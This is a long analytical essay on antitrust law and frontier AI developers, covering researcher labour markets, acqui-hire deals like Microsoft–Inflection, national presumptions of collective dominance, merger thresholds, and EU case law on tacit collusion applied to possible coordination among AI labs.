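An authority can demand payroll records, but they don't show what a researcher is worth. Pay is also hard to measure, since much of it may be shares in a private company whose value can change by far more than 5 percent in one funding round. Researchers may also accept lower pay for access to more chips, so an employer could make a job worse by cutting the researcher's computing budget without changing the salary.

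The authority would also have to decide who counts as a frontier researcher. Few people have designed and run the largest training runs, while very many have a doctorate in machine learning. A US court faced a similar problem in 2022, when the Justice Department challenged Penguin Random House's proposed purchase of a rival publisher, Simon & Schuster. Judge Florence Pan accepted a market for the rights to books that publishers expected to sell especially well, identified by author advances of at least $250,000. The five largest publishers had about 91 percent of that market. The merged firm would have had about half, and she blocked the deal.

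An authority could likewise define frontier researchers by pay, but their pay has risen so fast that a fixed threshold could bring hundreds of people into the market within a year although their skills had not changed. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million to hire them away from competitors. This bidding is also evidence that these employers were competing for staff, at least at the top of the market.

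The geographic market for researchers is also unclear. Some will move between San Francisco, London and Beijing, but others cannot get a visa or will not leave their families. California generally refuses to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, whereas British courts may enforce them if they are reasonable. A researcher in London may therefore be unavailable to rivals for months after resigning.

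Public data on where researchers work come mainly from conference papers and online career profiles. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and estimated that 42 percent of the top fifth of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28 percent in China. These shares are by country, not by employer. The estimate also misses people whose most valuable work is secret, a serious gap because frontier developers publish less than they once did.

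Career profiles are better for following moves between companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. An authority could use these profiles as it uses records of departing customers. If most people who left one frontier developer joined another, the developers would be one another's main competitors for staff. A single employer would have less power to cut pay if many left for universities, hedge funds or their own start-ups.

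No competition authority is known to have applied a market-share test to AI researchers. The law would allow one, since a company can be dominant as a buyer. The European Commission found British Airways dominant in buying the services of UK travel agents when its tickets made up just under 40 percent of those sold through them, and the EU courts upheld the decision. But authorities have mostly dealt with labour markets through the rules on agreements between companies, which do not require them to calculate a share of the workforce. In 2010 the US Justice Department brought a case against Google, Apple and four other technology companies over promises not to approach one another's staff. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included agreeing not to hire each other's employees.

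Unlike chips, researchers can also leave to found a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic in 2021. A developer with a large share of the best researchers may therefore be training its future competitors, and a share calculated on one date would not show this.

### Hiring a team without buying the company

A developer can gain a rival's researchers all at once by hiring most of its staff and paying to license its technology. The rival remains a separate company, so the deal may avoid merger reporting rules.

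In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its employees, and put Suleyman in charge of a new consumer AI division. Inflection had trained its own models and released a chatbot called Pi, and the year before it had raised $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection kept its name and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

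The CMA had to decide whether this was a merger. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The CMA looked at what Microsoft had gained in substance and concluded that it had acquired an enterprise, made up of a team with its know-how and the right to use the intellectual property the team had been working with. Hiring one or two people would be unlikely to meet this standard.

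The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK sales were too small to qualify, but the CMA could use the share-of-supply test, which covers a merger that creates or increases a share of at least 25 percent in some category of goods or services in the UK. The CMA has wide freedom to choose the category, which need not be a relevant market, and even a tiny increase is enough. Passing this test lets the CMA review a deal but is not evidence that the deal is harmful.

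The CMA assessed competition in consumer chatbots and the models behind them. Because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free, the CMA measured share by UK visits to chatbot websites. Inflection had a very small share of these visits and had been unable to keep its number of users growing. Competitors did not see Pi's conversational style, which Inflection had promoted as unusually empathetic, as an important threat. The CMA also found that Inflection's models put little pressure on Microsoft and that stronger developers remained. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 without an in-depth inquiry.

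This reasoning is sensible about Pi, but it covers only Inflection's product. Microsoft wanted people who could build its next models, and a share of chatbot visits doesn't measure that ability. An authority could have counted the teams worldwide that had trained a model of similar quality, and how many of them were still independent after March 2024. Enough independent teams might well have remained for the authority to clear the deal anyway.

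Other European authorities agreed that such a hire can be a merger. The European Commission considered that the arrangement transferred Inflection's market position to Microsoft. It dropped the matter in September 2024, after the Court of Justice ruled in another case that national authorities could not refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view that November, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

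Similar deals followed. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June 2024, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI that August in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding company Windsurf and hire its leaders. Meta bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. At the end of the year, Nvidia made a deal worth about $20 billion to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire its founder.

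American companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring employees or taking a non-exclusive licence does not normally count as buying an asset, which explains much of how these deals are structured. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that the agency would examine whether companies were using such hires to avoid merger review. US authorities can challenge a merger even if nobody had to report it, but in practice it matters whether they learn about a hire before the team has settled into its new job.

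Even under a strict policy, authorities would review these hiring deals one at a time. If Google, Microsoft and Meta each hired a team from a different start-up, an authority reviewing Google's deal would see one small addition to Google's staff, although all three teams would have added to the companies' combined share of experienced researchers.

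## Laws that presume dominance from a combined share

In some countries, the law presumes that a few leading firms are collectively dominant once their combined market share reaches a statutory threshold, unless the firms prove otherwise. The competition authority must still identify an abuse of that dominance.

### How the German presumption works

Section 18 of Germany's competition act presumes that three or fewer firms are dominant if their combined market share reaches 50 percent, and that five or fewer are dominant if it reaches two thirds. In the invented market, the four leading firms A, B, C and D have 34, 22, 14 and 11 percent. The presumption therefore applies to A and B with 56 percent, to A, B and C with 70 percent, and to all four with 81 percent.

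The firms can rebut the presumption by showing either that substantial competition between them is to be expected or that the group has no paramount position over its remaining competitors. They might support the first claim with records of customers moving between them or internal plans to undercut each other, and the second with evidence that the group loses customers to outsiders whenever it raises prices. Because competition between the firms must be "expected", evidence of a price war that has ended may not help them much.

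In a note for an OECD meeting in December 2024, Germany explained how its presumption of dominance affects the burden of proof. A single firm is presumed dominant at a 40 percent share. Until 2013 the threshold was one third, which firm A would have met. The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, must still investigate fully and take into account any evidence that favours the firm. The presumption decides the matter only if the evidence is inconclusive.

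Groups face a stricter rule because they must present the facts themselves and prove them if necessary. In the 2008 *Cargotec* case, the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court called this a "genuine reversal of the burden of proof". The Bundeskartellamt must still investigate relevant facts that the firms cannot reasonably know. This exception would matter to AI developers, since each knows its own prices and customers but should not have access to its rivals' confidential records.

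Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011, in a case about petrol stations, that firms' ambiguous behaviour could not overturn an assumption of uniform conduct based on the structure of the market. The falling prices of AI models are ambiguous, since lower costs could explain them as well as competition could. Under the German rule this uncertainty would count against the developers, whereas under Article 102 it counts against the authority.

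German courts have both upheld and rejected findings based on the presumption. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed a ruling that used the presumption to stop the publisher Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1. The same year it overturned a Düsseldorf court's ruling against a merger of the hearing-aid makers Phonak and GN Store Nord. The Düsseldorf court had held that the firms failed to rebut the presumption.

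The Bundeskartellamt cannot use the presumption to impose fines, because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt in those proceedings. The presumption is most useful in private lawsuits, where claimants have no powers of investigation. If a software company sued three developers for cutting off its access to their models, the developers would have to explain with facts why they were not dominant.

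The presumption is part of German law and does not apply under Article 102, where the authority must prove its case. But EU law lets member states adopt stricter rules on what firms do without an agreement. The Bundeskartellamt could therefore bring a case under the German act that would fail under the treaty.

### The thresholds in seven countries

Other countries put similar figures in their competition laws, but the share required and its legal effect vary. The last column of the table below covers A, B and C, which together hold 70 percent, and A and B alone, which hold 56 percent.

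| Country | Combined share in the statute | Firms excluded | Do the invented firms meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Up to three firms, 50%; up to five, two thirds | None by share | Yes |
| Ukraine | Up to three largest firms, more than 50%; up to five, more than 70% | None by share | Yes |
| Vietnam | Two firms, 50%; three, 65%; four, 75%; five or more, 85% | Below 10% | Yes, on share |
| South Korea | Up to three firms, 75% | Below 10% | No |
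| China | Two firms, two thirds; three, three quarters | Below 10% | No |
| Taiwan | Two firms, two thirds; three, three quarters | Below 10%, or very low sales | No |
| Japan | Two firms, more than 75% | None by share | No |

Germany, Ukraine, South Korea and China have true presumptions, which the firms can rebut. China's rules on abuse of dominance also tell officials to look beyond market shares and consider how consistently the firms behave, how transparent the market is and how similar the products are.

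Vietnam's thresholds apply only to firms that act together to restrict competition. A, B and C have a high enough combined share, but the Vietnamese authority would still have to show that they acted together. The rule is therefore much closer to European case law than its low thresholds suggest.

Taiwan uses its thresholds in the opposite direction. A firm that meets none of them generally does not count as monopolistic, but meeting one does not prove that it is. Two or more firms count as a joint monopoly only if they do not actually compete on price and together have the position of a monopolist. Taiwan's 75 percent threshold would therefore usually end a case against A, B and C before anyone had to consider their behavior.

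Japan's rule does not presume dominance. It defines a "monopolistic situation" in a large market, where the high share must be accompanied by serious difficulty for new entrants, prices that rise sharply or fail to fall, and excessive profits or selling costs. The Japan Fair Trade Commission may then order a firm to transfer part of its business, but it has never used this power, which the legislature created in 1977. Japan has no numerical presumption for ordinary cases either. The commission prioritizes investigating firms with more than about 50 percent of a market, according to the OECD's summaries of the national notes.

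### What the different thresholds reveal

No particular combined share marks the point at which firms begin to act as one. If one did, countries would probably not have chosen thresholds as different as 50 and 75 percent for three firms. In a market of six equal firms, any three have exactly 50 percent, so 20 different groups of three meet Germany's threshold. Ukraine avoids part of this problem by counting only the largest firms. Three equal firms meet South Korea's threshold only if each has at least 25 percent, which leaves room for at most one more firm of the same size.

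Vietnam and China set higher thresholds for larger groups because adding a firm always increases the combined share. Vietnam's thresholds are 50, 65, 75 and 85 percent, so each additional firm must add a substantial share. Germany's threshold rises only from 40 percent for one firm to 50 percent for three, which makes the rule easier for the larger group to meet.

The 10 percent minimum protects small firms in a market with one very large firm. If the three largest firms have 60, 9 and 8 percent, their combined share is 77 percent, but only the first is likely to have any power over customers. Read literally, the Chinese rule can have an odd result in borderline cases. If three firms have 36, 30 and 9.5 percent, the first two together fall short of two thirds, but all three together exceed three quarters. The first two would then be presumed dominant because of the share of a third firm that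 is itself exempt.

Whether the leading AI developers meet these thresholds depends on which published figures are used as much as on the country. Du's estimates for early 2026 put OpenAI at 34 percent and the four largest developers at 81 percent combined. The three largest must therefore have at least about 65 percent, because the fourth can have no more than a third of the remaining 47. That is enough in Germany and Ukraine and roughly enough in Vietnam, but the estimates do not show whether the three reach the 75 percent required in South Korea, China and Taiwan. On OpenRouter the top three had less than 51 percent, so even the German presumption might not apply. The three leading chatbots' combined 91 percent would exceed every three-firm threshold, but Claude's share may be under 10 percent, in which case the presumption would not cover Anthropic in South Korea and China.

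Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63 percent of the worldwide cloud computing market, well above the German threshold. Under Vietnam's law, that share would fall two percentage points short of the three-firm threshold, and Amazon and Microsoft alone would fall one point short of the two-firm threshold. Both gaps are well within the error of any market-research estimate.

### US and EU merger thresholds

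The United States has no presumption that several firms dominate a market together. The Sherman Act, its main antitrust statute, prohibits monopolisation by one firm and conspiracies to monopolise, and courts have generally refused to apply it to a "shared monopoly" without an agreement. American presumptions concern mergers, which a court may presume unlawful if they significantly increase concentration in an already highly concentrated market. The companies must then show why the merger would not harm competition.

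US agencies measure market concentration with the HHI. Their 2010 guidelines called a market highly concentrated above 2,500 and presumed harm from a merger in such a market if it added more than 200 points. In 2023 the agencies lowered these figures to 1,800 and 100, and added a presumption against mergers that give a firm more than 30 percent of the market and raise the index by more than 100. The invented market, with an HHI of about 1,993, is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines.

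The European Commission's 2004 merger guidelines are being replaced. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists the thresholds in the 2026 draft below which the Commission would usually expect no problem. They include a combined share below 25 percent, and a combined share below 50 percent if the HHI rises by less than 150. Three possible mergers in the invented market show how far the systems differ:

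| Merger | Combined share | HHI afterwards | Increase | US, 2010 | US, 2023 | EU draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 36% | 2,609 | 616 | Presumed harmful | Presumed harmful | Outside safe harbour |
| C and D | 25% | 2,301 | 308 | Likely scrutiny, no presumption | Presumed harmful | Outside safe harbour |
| A and one small firm | 35.9% | 2,122 | 129 | Likely scrutiny, no presumption | Presumed harmful | Inside safe harbour |

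C and D just miss the draft's safe harbour because their share is exactly 25 percent and has to be below that figure. A's purchase of a small rival would be presumed harmful in the United States but would normally cause no concern in Europe. A could buy three of the small firms one at a time, reaching 39.7 percent, before a purchase raised the index by more than 150 points. The Commission describes its thresholds as indicative, so it could still object. According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the draft also sorts shares into bands, and it would call A's original 34 percent "material" rather than "high".

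In September 2026 the Commission still planned to finish the reform by the end of the year, as Koenig (2026) reported in *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Until it adopts the new text, the 2004 guidelines apply.

After the change of government in the United States, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told his staff in February 2025 to keep using the 2023 merger guidelines, and the Justice Department did the same. Ferguson wanted stability between administrations and rejected calls to return to the 2010 text, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025) quotes a judge who saw no reason to reject them in favour of an earlier version.

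The change affects markets with about as many large firms as AI seems to have. Six equal firms have an HHI of 1,667, and a merger of two of them raises it to 2,222. That merger is presumed harmful under the 2023 guidelines but was not under the 2010 guidelines. According to ION Analytics, Timothy Muris, a former FTC chairman, predicted the new threshold would deter mergers, while Michael Kades of the Justice Department said the evidence would arguably support an even stricter one.

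Neither country's HHI threshold helps an authority identify a group of firms that already acts as one, because the thresholds apply only to mergers. The index can even be misleading. If A, B and C split their 70 percent almost evenly, the German presumption would still apply, but the HHI of about 1,791 would be just under the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

### The proposed 25 percent safe harbour for research

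Authorities also use combined shares to set safe harbours, under which cooperation between competitors is presumed lawful if their combined share is low enough. Since July 2023, an EU regulation has protected most joint research agreements between competitors with a combined share of up to 25 percent. US guidelines issued in 2000 had a general limit of 20 percent, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, arguing that such safe harbours had no basis in the antitrust statutes.

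The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the research organisation that objected to narrow AI markets, wants the United States to restore the 20 percent limit and adopt Europe's 25 percent limit for research. In its 2026 comments, ICLE argues that firms invest too little in research because others learn from it for free, and that joint projects let them share the cost. It also proposes a two-year grace period so that a successful collaboration does not lose its protection as soon as its members' shares grow. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also asks for the 20 percent limit to be restored.

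ICLE cites AI as an industry where legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, but its proposal would do little for the largest AI developers. In the invented market, C and D could barely fit within a 25 percent safe harbour, and A could not use it with anyone. Du puts OpenAI's share alone above 25 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic might qualify together if their market included everything on OpenRouter, where all American developers combined had about a third of the traffic, but they almost certainly would not in a market for frontier models.

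The withdrawn US guidelines contained a rule for research that may fit AI better. The agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration's effect on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do similar work. Counting capable laboratories avoids the difficulty of measuring shares by users or tokens, and it includes developers that have released nothing. But regulators would have to decide which laboratories were capable, and if they defined the work narrowly enough, they might count fewer than three.

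The opposing view is that serious harm can go unnoticed when shares are low. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, warned in *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026) that some joint projects disguise agreements that would be illegal at any share. ICLE's proposal excludes such agreements, but an authority that does not investigate below 25 percent may not discover them. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies had not issued the guidelines when aicentral later reviewed the matter in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

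### Arguments for and against presumptions

The main argument for a presumption of collective dominance is that the firms hold the evidence. Developers know what their customers pay, where departing customers go and how they expect rivals to react. The German system gives them a strong reason to hand over this information early, because they may lose the case if they don't. The German note describes this as the presumption's main function and as especially valuable in merger reviews, which the Bundeskartellamt must complete within five months. The argument is stronger than usual for AI because few reliable figures are public.

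Supporters also point to cases in which authorities demanded too much evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (2024) cites a review of studies of approved mergers, in which almost half of the analyses found price increases. Some of those mergers should probably have been stopped. But economists tend to study mergers that looked troublesome, so the proportion among all approved mergers may be lower. The finding is also weaker evidence about separate firms with a large combined share, because it concerns firms that became one company.

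Business at OECD, which represents companies in OECD discussions, accepts rebuttable presumptions only where experience shows that harm is probable. In its note to the 2024 meeting, it argues that no such experience supports the calls for new presumptions about digital markets and generative AI. Suppose the evidence is inconclusive for 50 groups of firms that reach a statutory threshold, and 15 of them act together. With a presumption, the authority would wrongly treat 35 groups as dominant. If it had to prove its case, it would miss 15. If 35 groups act together, the numbers are reversed. When both mistakes are equally harmful, the presumption makes sense only if more than half of the unclear groups act together.

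Nobody knows that proportion for AI developers. But wrongly presuming dominance is the less serious mistake, because the group pays nothing unless it also commits an abuse. Its members would mainly have to be more careful about their prices, contracts and refusals to supply. That caution could do harm if a developer held back an aggressive discount for fear of an exclusion case. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Presume at Your Peril* (2025) adds that presumptions are particularly risky where the authority that benefits from them also takes the first decision, as in Germany and at the European Commission.

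Officials at the 2024 meeting generally supported using presumptions to choose cases for closer study, not to decide them. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on the Use of Structural Presumptions* (2026), they acknowledged a trade-off between speed and accuracy and noted that competition can also fail in markets below the thresholds. Brazil and Egypt warned in their contributions that fixed figures can mislead in markets that change quickly.

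In 2020 Ukraine's competition authority began investigating the mobile operator Kyivstar, partly because it had a high, stable share of a concentrated market with barriers to entry. After examining Kyivstar's costs and tariffs, the authority concluded that the company faced significant competition and dropped the charge of dominance. Most customers who kept their number when they changed operator had moved to the smallest of the operators studied. Kyivstar was a single firm, but a group of AI developers could use similar evidence on costs, prices and customer switching to rebut a presumption of dominance.

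The European Commission has become more cautious about presumptions. Its 2024 draft of the Article 102 guidelines would have presumed that several kinds of conduct by dominant firms were harmful, and critics said this reversed the burden of proof without support in case law. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines* explains that the final version keeps fewer presumptions and ties them to judgments of the Court of Justice.

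A presumption would probably save less time in an AI case than in one about petrol stations. Petrol is much the same at every station, so officials can calculate shares from litres sold. AI developers would dispute whether free users, open-weight models and internal use belong in the total, and the authority bears the burden of proof on those questions, even in Germany. Shares also change quickly, as OpenAI's did on Du's estimates, so the presumption might apply to a different group of firms by the time a court had settled the calculation.

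## Showing that rival developers act as one

To find collective dominance under Article 102, an authority must show that separate firms act as one, whatever their combined market share. EU courts accept two ways of showing this. The authority can point to links between the firms, such as an agreement, or to a market in which each firm does best by competing less hard as long as the others do the same.

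Judges developed these two routes partly in abuse cases and partly in merger cases, where the Commission has to predict whether the remaining firms would start to coordinate after the deal.

### From glass makers to record companies

In 1988 the European Commission found three Italian makers of flat glass jointly dominant. They had large, stable market shares, regularly exchanged products, and set prices and terms that moved together. In 1992 the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) accepted that independent firms could be dominant together, for example if agreements or licences gave them a shared technological lead. Two AI developers that licensed each other a training method nobody else could use would come close to this example. But the court rejected the finding against the glass makers, largely because the Commission had reused its evidence of a cartel without showing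 joint power over the market. In *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny* (2025), the legal scholar Marinova criticises the judges for never explaining which links would have been enough.

The Court of Justice gave a clearer definition in 2000, in *Compagnie Maritime Belge*. The case concerned a liner conference, an association of shipping lines that agree on common freight rates, which carried over 90 percent of the cargo between northern Europe and what was then Zaire. When a rival began to compete, the conference scheduled "fighting ships" at specially low rates close to the rival's sailing dates, and its members shared the lost revenue. The court held that firms are collectively dominant if, from an economic point of view, they present themselves or act together as a collective entity. It said the conference agreement could make the shipping lines such an entity, but that neither an agreement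 nor any other legal link was necessary.

The route that does not require links between firms had already appeared in merger cases. In 1998 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision about potash producers, partly because a combined share of about 60 percent did not prove collective dominance. A year later the lower court upheld the Commission's ban on a merger that would have left two large platinum producers. It reasoned that in a concentrated, transparent market for a uniform product, each firm knows the other would match a price cut, so neither would gain by cutting.

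In the most important merger case, the Commission stopped the British tour operator Airtours from buying its competitor First Choice in 1999. Thomson had 27 percent of the UK market for short-haul package holidays, Airtours 21, Thomas Cook 20 and First Choice 11. The Commission expected the three remaining large companies to raise prices by offering fewer holidays than customers wanted. Any company that offered more would risk the others doing the same and causing a glut like that of 1995, when every operator had overestimated demand and had to sell off holidays at heavy discounts.

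The judges annulled the ban. The Court of First Instance's *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002) sets out three conditions for collective dominance without links:

- Each firm can see, precisely and quickly enough, whether the others are keeping to the common policy.
- Each firm has a lasting reason not to break away, because the others would retaliate and cancel its gain.
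- Competitors, new entrants and customers cannot upset the arrangement.

The Commission had not proved any of these conditions. Operators planned the holidays they sold a year or more ahead, making many separate choices of hotels, flights and dates, so they could not follow one another's plans in time. Any serious retaliation could not have come until a later season, and several hundred small operators could have offered more holidays if the large ones offered fewer. The court also considered the existing level of competition decisive, and the Commission had accepted that the four companies were not yet coordinating.

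It was unclear at first whether the three conditions applied outside mergers. The lower court applied them under Article 102 in 2005, after the French football agent Laurent Piau challenged FIFA's rules for players' agents. The court considered FIFA and the clubs collectively dominant but found no abuse.

The last of these cases began in 2004, when the Commission allowed Sony and Bertelsmann to combine their recorded music businesses, reducing the number of major record companies from five to four. Impala, an association of independent labels, challenged the approval. Oxera's *The Impala judgement* (2007) explains that the major companies could punish one that cut prices by excluding its songs from compilation albums, which made up 15 to 20 percent of the market. But the Commission thought prices were not transparent enough for the others to notice a cut.

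The lower court annulled the approval in 2006, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in *Bertelsmann AG and Sony Corporation of America v Independent Music Publishers* (2008). The Court kept the three conditions but warned against checking them off one by one. An authority must first describe a plausible way in which the firms could coordinate, then ask whether the market is transparent enough for that particular scheme. The Court also recognised that firms can coordinate by reducing quality, choice or innovation as well as by raising prices.

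Lawyers disagree about how hard the judgment makes it to prove a case. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *European Court Issues Landmark Judgment on Mergers in Concentrated Markets*, concludes that it restored a high burden of proof. The judges said that the standard is the same for every merger but that a complicated theory of harm is less likely to convince, so the two readings may have much the same result in practice.

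### The chapter on collective dominance in the 2026 guidelines

The European Commission's new guidelines on Article 102 have applied since 10 October 2026. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), the final text has a longer chapter on collective dominance than the 2024 draft, especially on tacit collusion.

The European Commission says that linked firms can be collectively dominant even if they operate at different levels of an industry. A cloud company and a model developer could therefore be collectively dominant if their partnership led them to act as one. Once the authority has shown that the firms act as one, it assesses the group's power much as it would a single firm's.

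For firms without links, the Commission adds a fourth factor, from the judgment on Sony and Bertelsmann, to the three from *Airtours*. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of what they are coordinating. This is easier in a stable, simple market with few firms that have similar shares, costs, capacity, products and degrees of vertical integration. But the Commission says firms without these similarities may still coordinate by following a market leader, or with the help of algorithms supplied by platforms or other companies.

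The Commission requires less evidence of punishment. It need not prove that any firm threatened or carried out retaliation, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough to deter a firm from cutting prices. If so, almost any group of firms earning more than competitive profits could meet this condition, and a case would depend mostly on whether the firms can see what the others do and whether outsiders can disrupt their coordination.

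Marinova's main objection to the draft is that the Commission borrowed its test from merger control, where it has to predict the future. In an abuse case the conduct has already happened, and she argues that it should count as evidence of collective dominance if it would make no sense for firms without joint power. She relies on *Irish Sugar*, a 1999 judgment in which the lower court accepted that an abuse could be one of the ways a joint dominant position shows itself. The Commission repeated this principle in two 2008 decisions about German electricity, but those decisions are weak support because the company involved, E.ON, settled by promising to sell assets, and no court tested the reasoning.

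The final guidelines partly address Marinova's objection by telling officials to consider how the firms interact and how the allegedly abusive conduct fits the suspected coordination. They don't specify how much weight such conduct should have. Giving it too much weight would risk a circular argument, in which the authority infers dominance from the conduct and then calls the conduct abusive because the firms are dominant.

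She also doubts that tacitly colluding firms would try to exclude rivals, since aggressive moves could disturb their own understanding. She expects the abuse to be high prices, whereas the guidelines deal with exclusion. The Commission says its section on dominance also applies to unfair pricing cases. The fighting ships case also shows that a group can exclude an outsider, although those shipping lines had an agreement to help them.

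Freshfields' *European Commission’s new Guidelines for assessing exclusionary abuses of dominance* (2026) points out that the guidelines bind the Commission but cannot create new liability for companies. Only the courts can decide whether the new chapter describes the law correctly.

### When holding back pays

Economists explain tacit collusion with a model in which firms set prices repeatedly. Suppose n firms sell identical products and, when they all charge the monopoly price, equally share a total profit of Π a year. If one firm charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns almost all of Π for a year. The others then permanently cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

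The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of a dollar earned next year. At an interest rate of about 5 percent it is 0.95. A firm that keeps to the high price earns Π/n every year, which is worth

(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth Π, so the high price lasts only if (Π/n) / (1 − δ) is at least Π. This simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain coordination, three need 0.667 and four need 0.75. Suppose three AI developers could together earn $300 million a year by coordinating. With a discount factor of 0.95, continuing to coordinate is worth $2 billion to each of them, while undercutting the others is worth only $300 million.

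Innovation can make collusion harder to sustain. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that a new invention ends the arrangement and its profits, next year's profit is worth only 0.665 times as much as this year's (0.95 × 0.7). Continuing to collude is then worth about $298.5 million, slightly less than the $300 million from undercutting, so the collusion fails.

That result is close, and it depends on the assumption that the others need a year to respond. If they could respond within three months, the arrangement would survive much faster innovation:

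| Equal firms | Lowest discount factor per period | Highest yearly chance of disruption, response after a year | Highest yearly chance of disruption, response after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 47% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 30% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.750 | 21% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 8% | 38% |

AI developers can change a posted price in a day, so under this model alone even a very inventive industry could collude. But the model makes collusion look too likely because it shows when an arrangement can last, not how it begins. The same firms could just as well go on competing. Marinova reviews research suggesting that firms that don't communicate rarely settle on a high price except in very simple markets, and that transparency alone doesn't lead them to one.

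Tacit collusion is also harder to sustain when firms are unequal. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2010) cites a two-firm version of the model in which the discount factor must be at least as high as the larger firm's share, because the smaller firm earns little from the arrangement and could gain the most by breaking it. In the invented market, A, B and C have shares of 34, 22 and 14 percent. C would receive only a fifth of the group's profit, so the three would need a discount factor of 0.8 instead of the 0.667 needed by three equal firms.

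Other assumptions fit AI poorly. A developer short of chips has less reason to undercut its rivals, because it cannot serve everyone a lower price would attract, but those rivals may also lack the chips to punish it. A developer that expects the first company with a much better model to win most of the market has more to gain from breaking away than one year's profit.

### Where the Commission has seen tacit collusion

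Davies and colleagues studied when officials expect tacit collusion. They searched 2,425 merger decisions that the Commission published between 1990 and 2004 and found only 62 in which it had seriously considered collective dominance. Those mergers covered 386 markets, and the Commission intervened against collective dominance in 44 of those markets. Apart from cases in which firms had structural links, almost all of the 44 had two large firms of similar size. *Airtours* was the only case with three large firms, and the Commission lost it in court.

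The study's statistical model predicted Commission decisions from the two largest firms' combined market share and the ratio between their shares. It was right about 80 percent of the time, excluding markets where the Commission had cited easy entry, strong buyers or a similar obstacle to collective dominance. If the leading firm had 40 percent, the model predicted a finding of collective dominance only if the second had at least 35 percent. Du estimates that in early 2026 OpenAI had 34 percent and its three closest rivals had 47 percent between them, which is far from two equal firms.

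The study shows what the Commission believed, and the Commission may have been too cautious. Laboratory experiments support the Commission's view, since players sometimes collude in pairs but rarely in groups of three or more. Evidence from real cartels does not, since surveys put the typical number of members in prosecuted cartels at between five and eight, and the members are often unequal. But cartel members can talk to one another, an advantage that developers lack if they merely watch each other's prices. After 2004 the Commission became more cautious still. In the 19 mergers between 2004 and 2007 in which it seriously considered coordination, it intervened on that ground in only four of 334 markets.

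### What AI developers could coordinate on

An authority accusing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google of collective dominance would have to begin with a specific scheme, as the Court of Justice requires. The table below lists four possible schemes and shows how well each meets the *Airtours* conditions.

| Possible common policy | Can the others see a breach? | Can they punish it? | Who could upset it? |
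|---|---|---|---|
| High API prices | Posted prices, yes; private discounts, no | Yes, by cutting prices, if they have the chips | Companies hosting open-weight models |
| Tight limits on free chatbots | Mostly, because users report them | Yes, by raising their own limits | Meta and others with many users |
| Slower release of better models | Only after the release | Only with a better model ready | Developers a few months behind |
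| Bans on using a model's answers to train competitors | The terms, yes; enforcement, no | Yes, by dropping their own bans | Open-weight developers that allow it |

Some evidence supports a claim of collusion on API prices. Developers publish their prices, rarely change them for existing models, and test each other's models on public benchmarks within hours of release. Du found no clear downward trend in the price of flagship models, although cheaper models fell sharply in price. An authority could argue that the leading firms have settled on a price for their best models and compete only for the cheaper work.

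The developers could answer that a flagship model in 2026 does far more than one in 2023, so if the price has stayed constant, the price for the same quality has fallen. Large customers also negotiate private discounts. A developer can also undercut its rivals without changing its posted price by releasing a model that needs fewer tokens for the same task. The others would see the new model but might need weeks to work out what it costs to use, and by then they might have released new models themselves.

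Slower releases would be harder to coordinate because companies keep their training plans secret. If one developer secretly trained a stronger model, the others might learn of it only when customers began to leave. Benchmark scores cover only released models. *Airtours* involved a similar problem, because the operators made their important decisions long before anyone else could see the results. The leading Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American ones on average, so if the American leaders held back for a year, Chinese developers would probably catch up unless their progress depends on copying the leaders.

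Open-weight models matter in most of these schemes, but many customers already reject them despite their much lower prices, so a small price increase by the leaders might drive away only customers with easy tasks. If an authority defined a separate market for the most difficult tasks, developers outside the leading group would look like much weaker competitors.

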